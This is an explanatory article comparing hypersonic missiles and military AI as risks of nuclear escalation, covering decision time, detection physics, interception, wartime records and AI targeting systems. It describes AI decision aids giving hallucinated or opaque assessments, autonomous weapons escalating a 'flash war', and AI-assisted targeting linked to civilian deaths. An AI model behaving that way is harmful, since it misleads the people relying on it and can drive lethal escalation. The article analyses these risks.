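# Hypersonic missiles and military AI compared as risks of escalation

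## What are hypersonic missiles and military AI, and why are they compared?

Hypersonic missiles are weapons that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can change course on the way to their target. Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise require human judgement, from sorting satellite images to picking targets. The two have little in common as machines, but writers on nuclear risk list them together, usually beside cyberattack and anti-satellite weapons, as technologies that could make war between nuclear powers more likely. One worry about both is that they could give leaders less time to check a warning of attack, making them more likely to act on a false warning or misread a true one.

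False warnings of attack have a long record. Bugos recounts in *Arms Control Tomorrow* (2023) that in 1983 a Soviet detection system signalled an incoming American missile attack. The officer who saw the signal took it for a computer error and did not report it up the chain of command. The *Introduction* to a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review* describes another case, from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. A bear set off the intruder alarm at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, and the alert spread through the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, it triggered the wrong alarm, the one for the start of a war. An officer caught the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Both episodes ended well because someone had time to question the alarm.

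Official policy also takes warnings into account. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the five conditions under which Russia's 2024 deterrence policy contemplates nuclear use. Two of them require "reliable data" about a launch, and one of those two includes hypersonic vehicles among the attacking craft. Russia keeps its silo-based and submarine-based strategic missiles ready to fire within minutes.

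### Stability and the minutes that remain

Strategic stability is a condition in which nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for more arms (arms race stability). It depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Submarines and mobile launchers provide that ability because they are hard to find.

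A government that trusts its second strike can afford to wait. It can let an apparent attack arrive, or fail to arrive, and answer afterwards. A government that doubts its second strike has a reason to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land, and only then does the clock press hard. The quantity at stake is decision time, which is a remainder:

decision time = flight time − time to detect − time to assess and report − time to carry out a response

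Warning time is the period between a missile's first detection and its arrival, or flight time minus the time to detect it. Decision time is what remains after subtracting the time needed to assess and report the attack and to carry out an order, so small changes in the other times can shorten it by a large fraction. In a hypothetical case, a missile flies for 15 minutes, detection takes 2, assessment and reporting take 5, and carrying out an order takes 4, which leaves the leader 4 minutes to decide. If the flight were 2 minutes shorter, a reduction of about an eighth, decision time would fall by half.

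Hypersonic missiles mainly affect flight time and detection, while AI mainly affects assessment and reporting, where it could save or lose minutes. The subtraction doesn't account for how well people use the minutes that remain, which is a large part of the argument about AI.

### How the missiles fly

A hypersonic glide vehicle is an unpowered, manoeuvring craft that a rocket carries up and releases. The rocket may be the same one that would launch a ballistic warhead. After release, a ballistic warhead coasts through space along an arc that a defender can largely predict, while the glider skims across the upper atmosphere at an altitude of roughly 30 km, using the air to turn, and then descends on its target. The glider loses speed as it turns and descends. Futter (2021), in *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology*, points out that this may make it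 easier than a ballistic warhead for some defences near the target to hit. It also gives off a lot of heat, which infrared sensors can in theory follow.

A hypersonic cruise missile flies within the atmosphere, powered by a scramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air moving through it at supersonic speed. Futter quotes NASA as likening this to "keeping a match alight in a hurricane". These missiles fly at an altitude of around 20 km, far above cruise missiles that fly close to the ground, so radar should in principle detect them more easily. They burn a lot of fuel, which makes them better suited to shorter ranges.

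Both types differ from older weapons in their sustained manoeuvre at lower altitude, not in their speed. The American Minuteman III, a ballistic missile, can exceed fifteen times the speed of sound. Bugos defines a hypersonic weapon by speed alone, which read literally includes every intercontinental ballistic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) adds the word "maneuvering" to the definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a glide vehicle arrives in minutes where an aircraft or a subsonic cruise missile would need hours, but it is no faster than a ballistic warhead. American sensors would probably detect the rocket launch, but nobody could work out from it where the glider would come down.

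Even manoeuvrability is a matter of degree. Some ballistic missiles carry re-entry vehicles that can steer, and Futter places gliders and ballistic missiles on one continuum. How much warning time a defender loses also depends on its equipment. A country without warning satellites has to wait for ground radar, so it may detect a low-flying glider later than it would a ballistic missile.

Russia's Kinzhal missile shows how loosely people use the label "hypersonic." It is usually launched from a modified MiG-31 fighter, and Kristensen and colleagues describe it as an air-launched ballistic missile that resembles the ground-launched Iskander. Bugos nonetheless counts its use in Ukraine in March 2022 as the first wartime use of the new hypersonic weapons. Kinzhal is neither a glide vehicle nor a scramjet missile, so Kinzhal strikes are weak evidence about either.

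### What the three powers have in late 2026

Avangard is the only deployed glide vehicle with intercontinental range, and Russia has few of them. Kristensen and colleagues' table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* lists 12 launchers with one glide vehicle each, in a land-based force that could carry up to 1,092 warheads. Two regiments at Dombarovsky operate them, but the second may not yet be fully operational, since construction there was still under way in March 2026. Russia's navy has Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile. The submarine *Perm*, commissioned in March 2025, is the first of its class to carry it, and Russia is also fitting it to its Admiral Gorshkov-class frigates.

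China has deployed the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries a glide vehicle. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) says the vehicle can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Such weapons create warhead ambiguity, which means a defender cannot tell which type of warhead is approaching. China has reportedly also tested a glide vehicle on a rocket that first enters orbit. Such a weapon could approach the United States over the South Pole, away from the sensors that watch the north.

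The United States is not building any nuclear-armed gliders, as far as the Congressional Research Service knows. Its Army has just put the first American hypersonic weapon, Dark Eagle, into service. On 25 November 2026, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relayed an interview in which Lieutenant General Frank Lozano told Breaking Defense that the first battery was "fully fielded". This means that soldiers have the equipment, but it doesn't show how well the weapon works. In March, Bloomberg Government's *Army 'Very Close' to Fully Fielding First US Hypersonic Missile* (2026) had reported both Lozano's optimism and Pentagon assessments that called for more testing before deployment. A battery has four launchers with two missiles each, according to DefenseScoop, so the first one has eight missiles. The stated range has grown from an earlier official figure of at least 2,775 km to about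 3,500 km, which TWZ's *New Dark Eagle Hypersonic Weapon Details Emerge* infers from Lozano's remarks.

The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike uses the same glide body and is designed to launch from Zumwalt-class destroyers and Virginia-class submarines. The Navy cancelled a separate air-launched missile, HALO, because of its cost, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional report examines hypersonic weapons development and strategic implications*. The Air Force has pursued a glider, the Air-Launched Rapid Response Weapon (ARRW), and a cruise missile, the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile (HACM). In 2023 Klare expected ARRW to enter service first, but Dark Eagle has overtaken it.

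| Weapon | Type | Range | Warhead | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard (Russia) | Glide vehicle on the SS-19 missile | Intercontinental | Nuclear | 12 deployed | *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* |
| Tsirkon (Russia) | Cruise missile | Regional | Listed with dual-capable naval weapons | Entering service on submarines and frigates | Kristensen and colleagues |
| Kinzhal (Russia) | Air-launched ballistic missile | Up to 2,000 km from a MiG-31K, counting the aircraft's own flight | Nuclear or conventional | In service, used in Ukraine | Kristensen and colleagues |
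| DF-17 (China) | Glide vehicle on a medium-range missile | 1,500–2,000 km | Nuclear or conventional | Deployed | Congressional Research Service; Klare |
| Dark Eagle (US Army) | Glide vehicle | At least 2,775 km | Conventional | First battery in service | Newsroom America; TWZ |
| Conventional Prompt Strike (US Navy) | Same glide body as Dark Eagle | Comparable to Dark Eagle | Conventional | Not yet in service in early 2026 | DefenseScoop |
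| ARRW and HACM (US Air Force) | Glide vehicle; cruise missile | Regional | Conventional | In development | Klare |

### Military AI is a family of uses

Military AI cannot be summarized in a similar table because armed forces use it for many tasks. Futter calls it "not one discrete system", and Bugos calls it an umbrella term. Five groups of uses matter for the risk of escalation.

The first is sensing and intelligence analysis. Software searches satellite images, radar returns and other data for signs of an attack or the position of enemy forces. This could improve warning, and it could also make it easier to find the mobile launchers and submarines that a second strike depends on.

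A decision-support system analyses information or recommends actions to a human, who formally makes the decision. Klare gives the example of Joint All-Domain Command-and-Control, a Pentagon project to help battlefield commanders handle the large volume of incoming data.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. One existing example is the Israeli Harpy drone, which loiters until it finds a target to strike. The US Air Force plans armed drones that would fly as "loyal wingmen" beside crewed aircraft and attack enemy fighters.

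Cyber and information operations form a fourth group. AI can help defend military networks or break into an opponent's, including the systems that launch missiles. It can also produce deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people.

AI is also used in nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Both Cold War superpowers automated parts of their early-warning systems, and when Futter wrote in 2021, most AI in nuclear forces still followed fixed if-then rules because operators could predict what such rules would do. Newer methods are less predictable, and the 2026 *Introduction* lists "hallucinations", false outputs that a system presents as fact, among the ways AI decision aids could fail in a crisis. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an enthusiast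 for military AI who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare in 2019 that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause".

These uses differ so much that a statement about "AI" and escalation is of little use unless it specifies which one. For example, an image classifier that spots a launch sooner and a drone that picks its own targets could have opposite effects on a crisis. The two technologies can also overlap, since cruise missiles already use a basic form of AI for guidance and Futter expects that hypersonic missiles could too.

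### How the two came to share a list

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published Futter's primer in March 2021 for a European Union network of think tanks. It covers five technologies: hypersonic weapons, missile defence, AI and automation, counterspace weapons, and computer network operations. Futter treats them together mainly because they are maturing at the same time and interact, so their combined effect matters more than that of any single one. Shorter warning times play a fairly small part in this argument. The larger worry about hypersonic missiles is that accurate conventional ones could destroy nuclear forces without the attacker using nuclear weapons, and AI that tracks hidden launchers would provide the targets. Yet Futter wrote partly to calm the debate, arguing that many of these dangers are older and more manageable than people suppose, and that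 AI that improves early warning might even help stabilise a crisis.

The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, followed with two reports in 2023. Klare's report covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles, cyberattack and automated command. It grew out of articles in the association's journal, *Arms Control Today*, including a 2019 piece on hypersonic weapons. Klare's main concern is that such technologies could blur the line between conventional and nuclear attack. If one side opened a conventional war with hypersonic strikes on radars and command posts, the other might mistake the strikes for the start of a nuclear first strike. That mistake is easier to make when nuclear and conventional forces share sensors, communications or bases, because an attack on one may look like an attack on the other. Klare calls this sharing "entanglement", a term taken from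 James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Bugos names four dangers that hypersonic missiles and military AI share, and puts a faster pace of conflict first. The others are greater uncertainty, a smaller human role and arms racing. Bugos links the faster pace to two risks, too little time and too much information, and the two technologies could produce both at once. A hypersonic missile leaves leaders fewer minutes to decide, while AI-enabled sensors give them more data than their staff can check in that time. They may then turn to more AI to sort the data and recommend a response. Experts in the project worried most about short- and medium-range missiles in a confrontation between Russia and NATO in Europe, and less about gliders on intercontinental missiles.

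This is based on expert opinion. The association held five online workshops with 12 to 20 participants each, and Bugos kept the risks that participants raised repeatedly and with great concern. This method can identify plausible ways for things to go wrong, but it can't measure how likely they are. Klare set out to describe the downsides to counter official enthusiasm. In *Speeding Toward Instability?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Montgomery and Yoshihara (2023) were less alarmed. They found hypersonic weapons "not uniformly a threat to stability" and unlikely to upset the balance between the United States and China in the way critics fear. Listing hypersonic weapons and AI together also doesn't mean they are equally dangerous, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel has asked whether AI is the greater danger.

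## How much decision time do hypersonic missiles take away?

In *An 'Arms Race in Speed'*, published in *Arms Control Today* in June 2019, Klare (2019) argued against hypersonic missiles largely because of how little time they would leave for decisions. Klare warned that they would cut the time between launch and arrival to ten minutes or less. Klare gave five minutes as the time a glide vehicle needs to cover 2,000 miles, so a defender might have only that long to assess an attack. With no time to learn whether the warheads were nuclear, the defender might assume the worst. Klare also warned that entanglement could make a conventional strike look like a nuclear one, and feared that leaders under such pressure would hand decisions to machines.

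The five-minute figure is wrong as a flight time. Covering 2,000 miles (3,219 km) in five minutes takes an average speed of 10.7 km/s, faster than a satellite in low orbit, which moves at about 7.8 km/s. A glider going faster than the satellite would climb out of the atmosphere unless it used lift to hold itself down. An intercontinental glider starts its glide at roughly 6 km/s, and would need about nine minutes to cover the distance even if it never slowed. *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, a Congressional Budget Office report, estimates that the American missiles would strike targets thousands of kilometres away in roughly 15 to 30 minutes.

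### Flight times between continents

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a long-range glider based on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle. Their model takes four forces (gravity, lift, drag and the apparent centrifugal force of flying round a curved Earth) and recalculates the glider's speed, heading and position from moment to moment. The equation for speed shows the cost of gliding:

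dv/dt = −(C·A / 2m)·ρ·v² − g·sin γ

Here v is speed, ρ the density of the air, m the glider's mass, g gravity and γ the angle of climb. C·A measures how much air resistance the glider's shape causes. The first term is drag, which a ballistic warhead avoids for most of its flight because it is in space. The air that holds a glider up also slows it down. In the model, a glider that starts at 6 km/s loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

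Tracy and Wright then compared the glider with a ballistic warhead of equal mass launched on the same type of rocket. They simulated two ballistic flights, an ordinary one that arcs more than 1,000 km above the Earth and a "depressed" one that follows a flatter, shorter path. The glider took 25 minutes from western Russia to the eastern United States, compared with roughly 30 minutes for the ordinary ballistic flight. The depressed flight was slightly faster than the glider. A few minutes can be a large share of decision time, but a country can also save those minutes by flying a ballistic missile on a depressed path.

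Claims of larger time savings usually assume that the hypersonic missile is launched from closer to its target. In 2019 the head of US Strategic Command told senators that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes to arrive and that a hypersonic weapon could take half that, "depending on where it is launched from". Tracy and Wright object that a ballistic missile fired from the same short distance would save just as much time.

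Submarines have long provided such spots. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, cites the Chinese nuclear policy expert Li Bin's figure that a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 km away arrives 14 minutes after launch. Chyba therefore asks in which scenarios gliders would give less warning than submarines already do. The modelling provides no evidence that they would in an attack from Russian or Chinese soil on the United States, or the reverse.

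The model's weak point is that the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, may not be a good stand-in for newer gliders, a question Breaking Defense (2021) raised in its coverage of the Pentagon's reply. Tracy and Wright accept that a higher lift-to-drag ratio would give a glider more speed and range. The public knows little about the aerodynamics of Avangard, the one intercontinental glider in service, so the 25-minute figure could be somewhat off for it. But the model probably overstates the speed and range of the newer American gliders, because their conical shape produces less lift for the same drag than the HTV-2's wedge.

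### When the defender finds out

A glider can also shorten decision time by showing up late. Ground radar cannot see past the curve of the Earth, so the distance at which it can first detect an object depends on the object's altitude:

d = R · arccos(R / (R + h))

A glider at an altitude of 40 km comes over a radar's horizon about 710 km away, and a ballistic warhead at 1,000 km does so about 3,360 km away. If both move towards the radar at 6 km/s, it gives roughly two minutes' warning of the glider and nine of the warhead. Suppose that assessment takes five minutes and carrying out an order takes four. Those two steps would use up all nine minutes of warning of the warhead, and the glider would arrive before the assessment was finished.

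Two minutes is pessimistic, since a glider slows down over a long flight. At 3 km/s, it would cover the same 710 km in about four minutes. The gap is smaller still for a regional missile. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes an estimate by RAND, an American research organisation, that on a 3,000 km flight, ground radar would detect a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about 6 minutes before. The horizon formula also gives six minutes for a glider that averages 2 km/s on its final approach. The "five minutes for 2,000 miles" may come from this RAND estimate, since 3,000 km is 1,860 miles and Klare's article cites the RAND report.

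Besides ground radar, the United States and Russia have had infrared satellites since the 1970s. These detect the hot exhaust of a large rocket whether it carries a glider or a ballistic warhead, so warning begins near launch in both cases. This closes most of the gap in warning time that radar alone would leave. The glider itself also glows in infrared, because air friction heats its surface to well over 1,000°C. Tracy and Wright calculated that a glider starting at 6 km/s would stay visible to the older American satellites for the first 19 minutes of its glide, or about three-quarters of its maximum glide range. Newer satellites could follow it nearly the whole way.

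American officials have been less confident about tracking. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, said that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than what American satellites normally track, and the Congressional Research Service reports that officials consider existing sensors inadequate for detecting and tracking them. Tracy and Wright reply that the officials were comparing gliders with rocket exhaust, and should have compared them with the faintest source a satellite can detect. They had to estimate that limit from public data, including a 2004 study of a hypothetical satellite, so the dispute remains open. It matters more for shooting a glider down than for warning a leader, because the launch is bright enough for satellites to see even if they can't track the glider afterward.

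A country that has neither such satellites nor an ally that shares data from them still faces the full radar gap. In 2021 China was reportedly building a satellite warning system with Russian help. An attacker could also blind the satellites before launching its missiles.

### Shorter distances

Most new hypersonic missiles are regional weapons, and here Klare's "ten minutes or less" is more plausible. Wright and Tracy returned to the subject in *Hypersonic Weapons: Vulnerability to Missile Defenses and Comparison to MaRVs* (2023), which covers ranges up to about 3,000 km. They give a formula for the duration of a glide:

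t = (L/D · Vₑ / 2g) · ln[ (1 + V₁/Vₑ)(1 − V₂/Vₑ) / ((1 − V₁/Vₑ)(1 + V₂/Vₑ)) ]

L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, Vₑ is about 8 km/s (roughly orbital speed), and V₁ and V₂ are the speeds at the start and end of the glide. If a missile like Dark Eagle flies 3,000 km and glides for the second half, with an L/D of 2.6, a starting speed of 3.5 km/s and a final speed of 1.5 km/s (Mach 5), the glide alone lasts about ten minutes. The rocket's climb and the coasting phase add to that. A total flight time of ten minutes fits a launch from roughly 1,000 km away.

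A ballistic missile would be no slower than a hypersonic glider. Wright and Tracy compared gliders with ballistic missiles whose warheads can steer as they re-enter the atmosphere. When the warhead flies a moderately flattened path, a glider that slows to Mach 5 takes about 20% longer than the warhead over 1,000 km and about 30% longer over 2,000 to 3,000 km.

Gliders may still reduce decision time where they replace aircraft or subsonic cruise missiles, or where there was no missile before. In Europe, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had kept American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km out of service for decades, and Klare was writing just before the United States left it. A glider that either country deploys there now shortens the flight time nearby countries face. A new ballistic missile of the same range would also shorten it, so the return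 of medium-range missiles is the larger cause of the lost time.

The belief that hypersonic missiles shorten decision time can be dangerous even where the physics doesn't support it. Chyba cites Joshua Pollack, the editor of *Nonproliferation Review*, who wrote that this perception was encouraging China's military to discuss putting its nuclear forces on higher alert and keeping submarines on continuous patrol. Continuous patrols could make China's ability to retaliate more secure, but keeping missiles on higher alert leaves less time to catch a false alarm.

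### What it carries and where it is going

Klare's other two concerns depend less on the exact number of minutes. Warhead ambiguity would remain even if a missile took an hour to arrive, since neither radar nor infrared satellites can show what is inside a warhead. Extra time would still let officials count the missiles, telephone the other side or look for signs that its nuclear forces are moving.

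The United States puts only nuclear warheads on its long-range ballistic missiles. After 2001, planners considered gliders for conventional strikes partly because a different kind of missile would be harder to mistake for the start of a nuclear attack, Wright and Tracy explain. This advantage depends on everyone believing that gliders carry conventional warheads, and Avangard and the DF-17 have made that harder to believe. Klare notes that worry about such confusion led Congress to bar funding for gliders on intercontinental missiles, which helped push the Pentagon towards medium-range weapons.

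Entanglement raises the risk of escalation through the damage a missile does. If a conventional strike destroys a Chinese radar that also watches for nuclear attack, China will find it harder to see a second wave coming. A country unsure whether it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack then has a reason to act before it loses the rest of its warning system. Any accurate missile could start this sequence, but hypersonic missiles make it more likely, mainly because their buyers want them for prompt attacks on well-defended radars and command posts. The Congressional Research Service adds that if both sides own weapons for such attacks, each may believe it has to strike first.

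Because a glider can turn, its target is also harder to predict than a ballistic warhead's. Dean Wilkening of Johns Hopkins University, whom Chyba quotes, argues that the targets of hypersonic weapons will be "difficult to discern until the last few minutes before impact". Chinese leaders might then launch nuclear weapons in response to missiles aimed only at an airfield.

The modelling supports a limited version of the claim that a glider can keep its target uncertain by manoeuvring. Turning costs a glider speed and range. To change course by 25 degrees at 4 km/s, it must build up a sideways speed of about 1.7 km/s, which is itself hypersonic. The area it can threaten therefore shrinks as it flies. Tracy and Wright calculate that by the time it became too dim for the newer American satellites to detect, it could fly at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side. That region is about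 the size of Pennsylvania, still large enough to contain both an airfield and a nuclear command post. The glider would have slowed to 1.6 km/s by then, so flying the last 400 km would take more than four minutes. Of the ways gliders could mislead a well-equipped defender, this uncertainty about the target has the best technical support, and it affects what leaders know rather than how long they have to decide.

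### Shooting them down

Defences affect decision time because a leader who expects to stop some of the incoming missiles has less reason to launch before they land. Interceptors that work in space cannot reach a glider once it is gliding, but the American Patriot system may be able to hit one near its target. To hit a dodging target reliably, an interceptor must be able to turn two to three times as sharply as the target, and turning force rises with the square of speed. Using estimates for Patriot's best interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, Wright and Tracy found that it must be about as fast as its target to meet this requirement. The PAC-3 MSE flies at about Mach 6. To stay faster than that for most of its final dive, a glider would have to begin the dive at about Mach 10, which would mean starting a 1,000 km glide at about Mach 13.

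Dark Eagle, which starts at about Mach 10 to 12, would therefore be vulnerable at the end of a long flight. In C4ISRNET's *Drag race hypersonic threats are slow enough for US missile defenses* (2023), the two researchers extended the claim to the Navy's SM-6 interceptor, although their paper had found that the SM-6 may be too slow. A Patriot battery protects only a few tens of kilometres around itself, so it could guard a command post, but guarding a country would take an enormous number of batteries.

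### The record in war

In May 2023, Patriot crews in Ukraine began shooting down some of Russia's Kinzhal missiles. More recently, Russia has been firing Tsirkon (also spelled Zircon) missiles at Kyiv and other cities. Russia advertises Tsirkon as a hypersonic cruise missile, but Ukraine's military intelligence agency describes it as a solid-fuelled missile that flies a nearly ballistic path and is slower than previously believed, according to *Ukraine's military intelligence reveals capabilities of Russian Zircon missiles* (Rushton, 2026). Ukraine is a party to the war and has reason to belittle the weapon. But if the agency is right, Tsirkon strikes, like Kinzhal strikes, are weak evidence about glide vehicles and true hypersonic cruise missiles.

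Ukraine now intercepts few of the ballistic and hypersonic missiles that Russia fires. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that air defences shot down 26 from September to late November 2026. The 8% is based on an open-source estimate of 331 launches. 24 Канал's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026) relays that estimate and the explanation that Patriot missiles are in short supply. Most of the intercepted missiles were probably ordinary ballistic ones. For October, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 11 Iskander-M and KN-23 missiles, one Zircon and no Kinzhal.

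So Patriot's early successes against Kinzhal and the 8% figure from late 2026 don't show that hypersonic missiles have become better at evading defences. The later figure covers a different mix of weapons and includes missiles that went unchallenged because no interceptors were left. It does show that a defence that works in principle may give a leader little reassurance once interceptors run low.

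No launch against Ukraine is publicly known to have been mistaken for a nuclear attack. Shortly before Russia fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at the city of Dnipro in November 2024, it notified Washington through a channel for reducing nuclear risks, according to the Pentagon. The war is a weak test of warhead ambiguity because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to launch in error, and after years of conventional strikes observers expect the next missile to be conventional too. Bloomberg's *Why the US Is Playing Catch-Up on Hypersonic Weapons* (2026) reports that American commanders asked in April 2026 to send Dark Eagle to the Middle East for possible use against Iran. Iran would also have been a target without nuclear weapons.

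The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to the feared situation, since both have nuclear weapons. A Pakistani official reportedly said afterwards that the military had about 30 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. The figure is a politician's recollection, but the horizon formula makes it believable. BrahMos flies at about Mach 3, or 1 km/s, and can fly very low. At an altitude of 70 m, a ground radar would first see it 30 km away, half a minute before impact.

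*Hypersonic Weapons Affect South Asia Too*, a 2019 letter in *Arms Control Today*, pointed out that India is developing with Russian help BrahMos-2, a hypersonic successor to its supersonic BrahMos missile. If BrahMos-2 cruised at 20 km, as such missiles typically do, radar could detect it about 500 km away. At Mach 7, that would give Pakistan around four minutes of warning if India fired it from at least that far away.

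## How does military AI change the time and quality of decisions?

AI most affects the steps of assessment and reporting. In the earlier hypothetical case of a 15-minute flight, these steps took 5 minutes, and the leader had 4 minutes left to decide. If software cut the 5 minutes to 3, the leader would have 6. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that recognizing a launch faster could "buy back time" that faster missiles take away. But an opponent can also use AI to plan and strike faster, which leaves the leader less time.

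AI can also change how often the assessment is wrong, and this may matter more than the minutes. The chance that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose that the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 days without an attack. An alarm then has about a 1% chance of being real. If better software cut the false alarm rate to one in a million, an alarm would have about a 50% chance of being real. But if a crisis raised the daily chance of an attack to one in a thousand, even an alarm from the original system would be about 91% likely to be real. Whoever judges an alarm therefore needs to know about the political situation as well as the sensors.

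Years of quiet operation can show how often a system raises false alarms, but not how it would perform in a crisis, when forces are moving and an enemy may be feeding it false data. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train warning software on simulated nuclear attacks because there is no large set of real ones.

### Faster targeting

The clearest recent example of AI speeding up military operations is the American and Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports to identify possible targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The commentary *America's AI War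 Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) recounts that, before the war, an American unit of twenty people had used Maven to match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that needed more than 2,000.

A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but people can spend longer than that on each target if several work at once. If each check took ten minutes, seven people on duty at all times could check a thousand targets in a day. The time available for review therefore depends partly on how many people a military assigns to it. Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, said that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. Kahn and colleagues think that is probably wrong, and say Lavender's use reflected the levels of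 confidence Israeli commanders would accept.

On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so it is unclear how much AI contributed. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause such deaths, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of AI targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

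Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the war did not test whether such speed leads to nuclear escalation. Horowitz argues that a nuclear-armed government could fear losing a conventional war before it had time to make a reasoned decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then plan to launch on warning, or authorise commanders in advance to fire. The first day in Iran gives such a government a concrete reason to worry, although the attack also depended on aircraft, missiles and intelligence. Horowitz also offers a counterargument: nuclear war plans already allow for a conventional war going badly, though this is less reassuring where nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

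### Advice that people cannot check

SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 paper by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, argues that AI can raise nuclear risk even if nobody connects it to a nuclear weapon. Much of their concern is about decision-support systems whose reasoning the user can't see. Suppose such a system reports, during a conventional war, that enemy missile units have left their bases and are probably preparing to attack. The units may only be dispersing for safety. Staff can't tell which data produced the warning, and checking it would take time they don't think they have, so they pass it on. The leader still makes the decision, but bases it on a guess that appears to be an established finding.

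Chernavskikh and Palayer think AI is better at predicting where a ballistic missile will land than at inferring what an enemy intends, and the course of a crisis often depends on intentions. A false assessment is more dangerous in Russia or the United States, which can launch within minutes, than in a state that needs longer because it stores its warheads apart from its missiles. The paper identifies ways that escalation could happen but does not estimate how likely they are.

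Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too much. Horowitz gives the example of American Patriot crews in 2003 who trusted their system's faulty identification and fired on friendly forces. People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. They also cite research that found more automation bias when software was consistently accurate, so better software doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

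Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to such advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The researchers then gave them a recommendation, sometimes a wrong one, told them it came from either an AI or a human analyst, and let them change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

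The cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. Cadets switched more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5%) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). They switched about equally often whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training. But the cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is about what guessing would produce. The cadets may therefore have switched less because they were more confident in their answers. The experiment also could not reproduce the stress of a real attack.

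These findings bear on Horowitz's main claim that psychology and organisations will shape AI's effect on nuclear risk more than the technology will. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a new technology. At first people trust it too much. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves, and eventually their trust matches its performance. The first period is the most dangerous for strategic stability, but the second is also risky because officers might ignore software that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz argues that both AI and hypersonic missiles can make war seem faster, but only AI combines that speed with overconfidence and "the offloading of judgment to an algorithm". Horowitz acknowledges there is little evidence yet about AI in nuclear forces, so this remains a theory.

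### Machines reacting to machines

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre warned of a "flash war", comparing it to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes before they recovered. In a flash war, one side's autonomous weapon would misread a manoeuvre and fire, the other side's weapons would fire back, and the exchange would spread before commanders understood how it had started. No authority can halt both sides of a battle the way stock exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

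RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports a war game with human players in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The game shows that players can find this danger plausible, but one game can't establish how often it would occur. A fight between drones would give no one a reason to use nuclear weapons unless it spread to something more valuable, such as a warning radar or a missile base.

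### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could also make leaders less willing to wait by exposing the forces they rely on for a second strike. Software can combine drone images, radar returns and undersea sensor data faster than analysts can. But an attacker must also hit a mobile launcher before it moves away. If the launcher can drive in any direction, the area it could be in is

A = π·(v·t)²

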